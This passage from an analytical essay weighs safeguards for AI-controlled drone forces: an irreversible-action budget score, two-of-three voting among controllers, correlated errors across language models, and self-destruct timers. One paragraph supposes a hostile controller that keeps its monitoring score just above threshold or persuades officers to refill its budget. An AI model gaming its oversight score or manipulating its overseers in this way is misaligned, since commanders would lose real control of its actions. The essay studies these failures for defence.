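The last figure, 0.86, is hard to reconcile with the reading at 33 minutes, when the lowest measure was the remaining budget for irreversible actions, at 0.71. Actions already taken keep counting against that budget, so the score could reach 0.86 only if the commander had refilled it, and Sahoo does not mention a refill.

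This problem affects the design as well as the example, because the budget measure falls with every irreversible action, even when the mission is going as planned. Each drone in the example has a cap of 5. An armed drone with the same cap would fall to 0.8 after one weapon release, 0.6 after two and 0.4 after three. After the third release, it would be limited to reversible actions, although its cap nominally allows five releases and a human might have approved all three.

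Commanders could refill the budget every few shots, but they might soon do so without thinking. A low score could also then mean either that the controller was ignoring orders or that it had carried them out. Enforcing the cap separately and leaving it out of the score would be better.

The example also depends on a commander who knows the target is false. The framework measures disagreement between people and the AI, so it cannot detect a mistake they share. The Patriot crew and its software agreed that the Tornado was a missile, so the belief gap on that question would have been close to zero.

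### Two votes out of three

Instead of monitoring one controller, an army could run three and let machines attack only when at least two agree. If each controller fails dangerously in 1% of missions and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together is:

**3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%**

That is about 34 times safer than one controller. But if a tenth of each controller's faults are common to all three, those faults alone make the vote fail in 0.1% of missions. Independent faults add about 0.02%, for a total of about 0.12%.

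| Share of faults common to all three | Chance that the vote fails | Failures in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 3 |
| One in ten | 0.12% | 12 |
| Half | 0.51% | 51 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

Stricter voting would not help much. Requiring all three controllers to agree would stop almost all independent faults, but if a tenth of faults were shared, the risk would still be 0.1%. An army therefore gains more from making its controllers different from one another than from adding votes.

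### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies have many errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

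Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. An army that bought the three best models from three companies might therefore get less protection than it expected.

One model is also a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. A controller used to check another controller's proposed attacks would tend to approve the mistakes that both were prone to make.

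*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker models could also outvote the best one.

For a robot force, how often every model is wrong at once is a more useful figure, because two controllers that are both wrong about whether to attack automatically agree. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%.

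Flawed test questions may explain some of these common errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, but in at least one case the models agreed because the question was flawed. These studies also tested knowledge of subjects such as law, not military judgment, so they cannot show which row of the table applies to a real controller. They do suggest that the top row is very optimistic for three language models.

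Controllers of different kinds should share fewer faults. An army might combine a language model with a program that follows fixed rules, much like Arkin's governor, and give each its own sensors. A human could cast the third vote when there is time. Each machine should count the votes itself, because a fault in a central vote counter could override all three.

### The failures each measure could stop

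The table compares the three approaches on the five routes into a war-like state.

| Route | Limits in each machine | Sahoo's framework | Two-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming makes the force attack alone | Stops it when permission expires | Restricts it after a missed update | Stops it if machines need votes for each attack |
| Two forces escalate | Limits the number of attacks | Forces a pause when the budget runs out | Little help |
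| An order leaves something out | Helps if a time or area limit covers the gap | May reveal it in tests before the mission | Little help, since all three get the same order |
| The model changes | Limits the harm | May detect that corrections have stopped working | Helps if the army updates the controllers separately |
| The controller has false information | Limits the harm | Helps if the operator knows better | Helps if the controllers use different sensors |

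Voting among controllers does little to prevent escalation. In the imagined clash between North and South, three properly working controllers on each side would have voted for every step. A limit on the number of attacks would have worked better.

Limits built into the machine help whichever way the AI turns war-like, because they don't depend on identifying what has gone wrong. For the same reason, they cannot prevent a first wrong attack that falls within the limits. An army also needs a vote or human approval where a single shot could be catastrophic, such as an attack on a nuclear power's warship.

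A controller that deliberately worked against its operators would be harder to stop. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents but not as the main defence against a hostile AI, which can adapt to whatever people do. Such a controller might learn to keep its score just above 0.6, or persuade officers to refill its budget. A lock that needs a signature it cannot forge would be much harder to get around. Gruetzemacher also advises removing the threat before lifting containment, which for a robot force means finding the fault before anyone restores permission to attack.

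### Cost, speed and enemy exploitation

The objection about cost is stronger than it first appears, because an army would have to pay for three separate controller designs. Three copies of one controller would be cheap to run, but they would all have the same faults. The Pentagon is offering up to $100 million in prizes for drone-command software, while 10,000 of its cheap attack drones would cost at most about $55 million. A second and third controller could therefore cost more than the drones they command. But the army would pay to develop them only once and could use them for every force it owned.

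Speed is a problem mainly when a human has to approve attacks. At 20 attacks a minute, a cap of 50 attacks per approval requires a new human decision every two and a half minutes, which would be far too slow against hundreds of incoming drones. Armies could exempt defensive shots from the cap. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article that Issues in Science and Technology's *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (2018) summarises, instead proposes letting fast "AI Guardians" oversee the weapons. This would solve the speed problem, but the guardians might make the same errors as the controller.

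Enemies would try to turn the safeguards against the force, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". An enemy could feed in false data to lower the score, which would take drones out of the fight without attacking them, or fake strange behaviour so that the system isolates healthy machines. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them slightly at random and including such attacks in tests. An enemy could also exploit the safeguards without hacking, by using cheap decoys to exhaust a cap on attacks or by parking its launchers beside a hospital, where the governor forbids attacks.

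Tight limits on a robot force make sense in peacetime, even if an enemy can exploit them, because wrongly holding fire usually loses little, while wrongly attacking could start a war. During a war, commanders would have good reasons to loosen the limits. The command to switch from peacetime to wartime limits would then be one of the most dangerous in the system, so it should require signatures from several people and never come from the controller.

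### Tests on real forces

Human supervision and limits on targets and areas are already common. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Operators watch almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Many are fixed in place. This experience comes mainly from separate weapons, such as the guns that defend a ship against missiles, so it provides little information about thousands of mobile machines under one controller.

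The other measures have had much less testing and use. Arkin built his prototype with a $300,000 Army grant and told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use it. The Pentagon has not announced any use of it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that the governor's next version was for healthcare and monitored interactions between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Sahoo's framework still needs experiments to set its thresholds, and no army has published a test of voting among AI controllers on a real force.

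Expiry has the longest combat record, because armies have used mines and bomblets that destroy themselves. GAO's *Military Operations*, a report by US government auditors, found that American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. More of these mines failed than expected, according to the auditors' findings cited in POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*. The Department of Defense disputed parts of the auditors' draft report, but Human Rights Watch found that many American commanders and soldiers did not trust the technology.

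The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, shows how far combat results can differ from a maker's figures. The manufacturer put its failure rate below 1%, Inter Press Service reported. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) studied its performance in combat, including in Lebanon, and concluded that the real rate was probably around 10%, according to Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study. Even a 1% failure rate among all the bomblets used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 unexploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*.

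If the timers in a robot force failed as often as the M85, 1,000 of 10,000 machines would stay armed after their deadline. Electronic timers may well be more reliable, but an army should not rely on the maker's tests alone to confirm this.

Engineers can also choose what happens when a part breaks. A bomblet becomes safe only if its self-destruct mechanism works, so a broken mechanism leaves it dangerous. A drone's weapon could instead stay locked unless the drone keeps receiving fresh permission, so a broken timer or receiver would usually disarm it. More drones would then fail to fire when their commanders needed them, so an army would have to buy extra drones to compensate.
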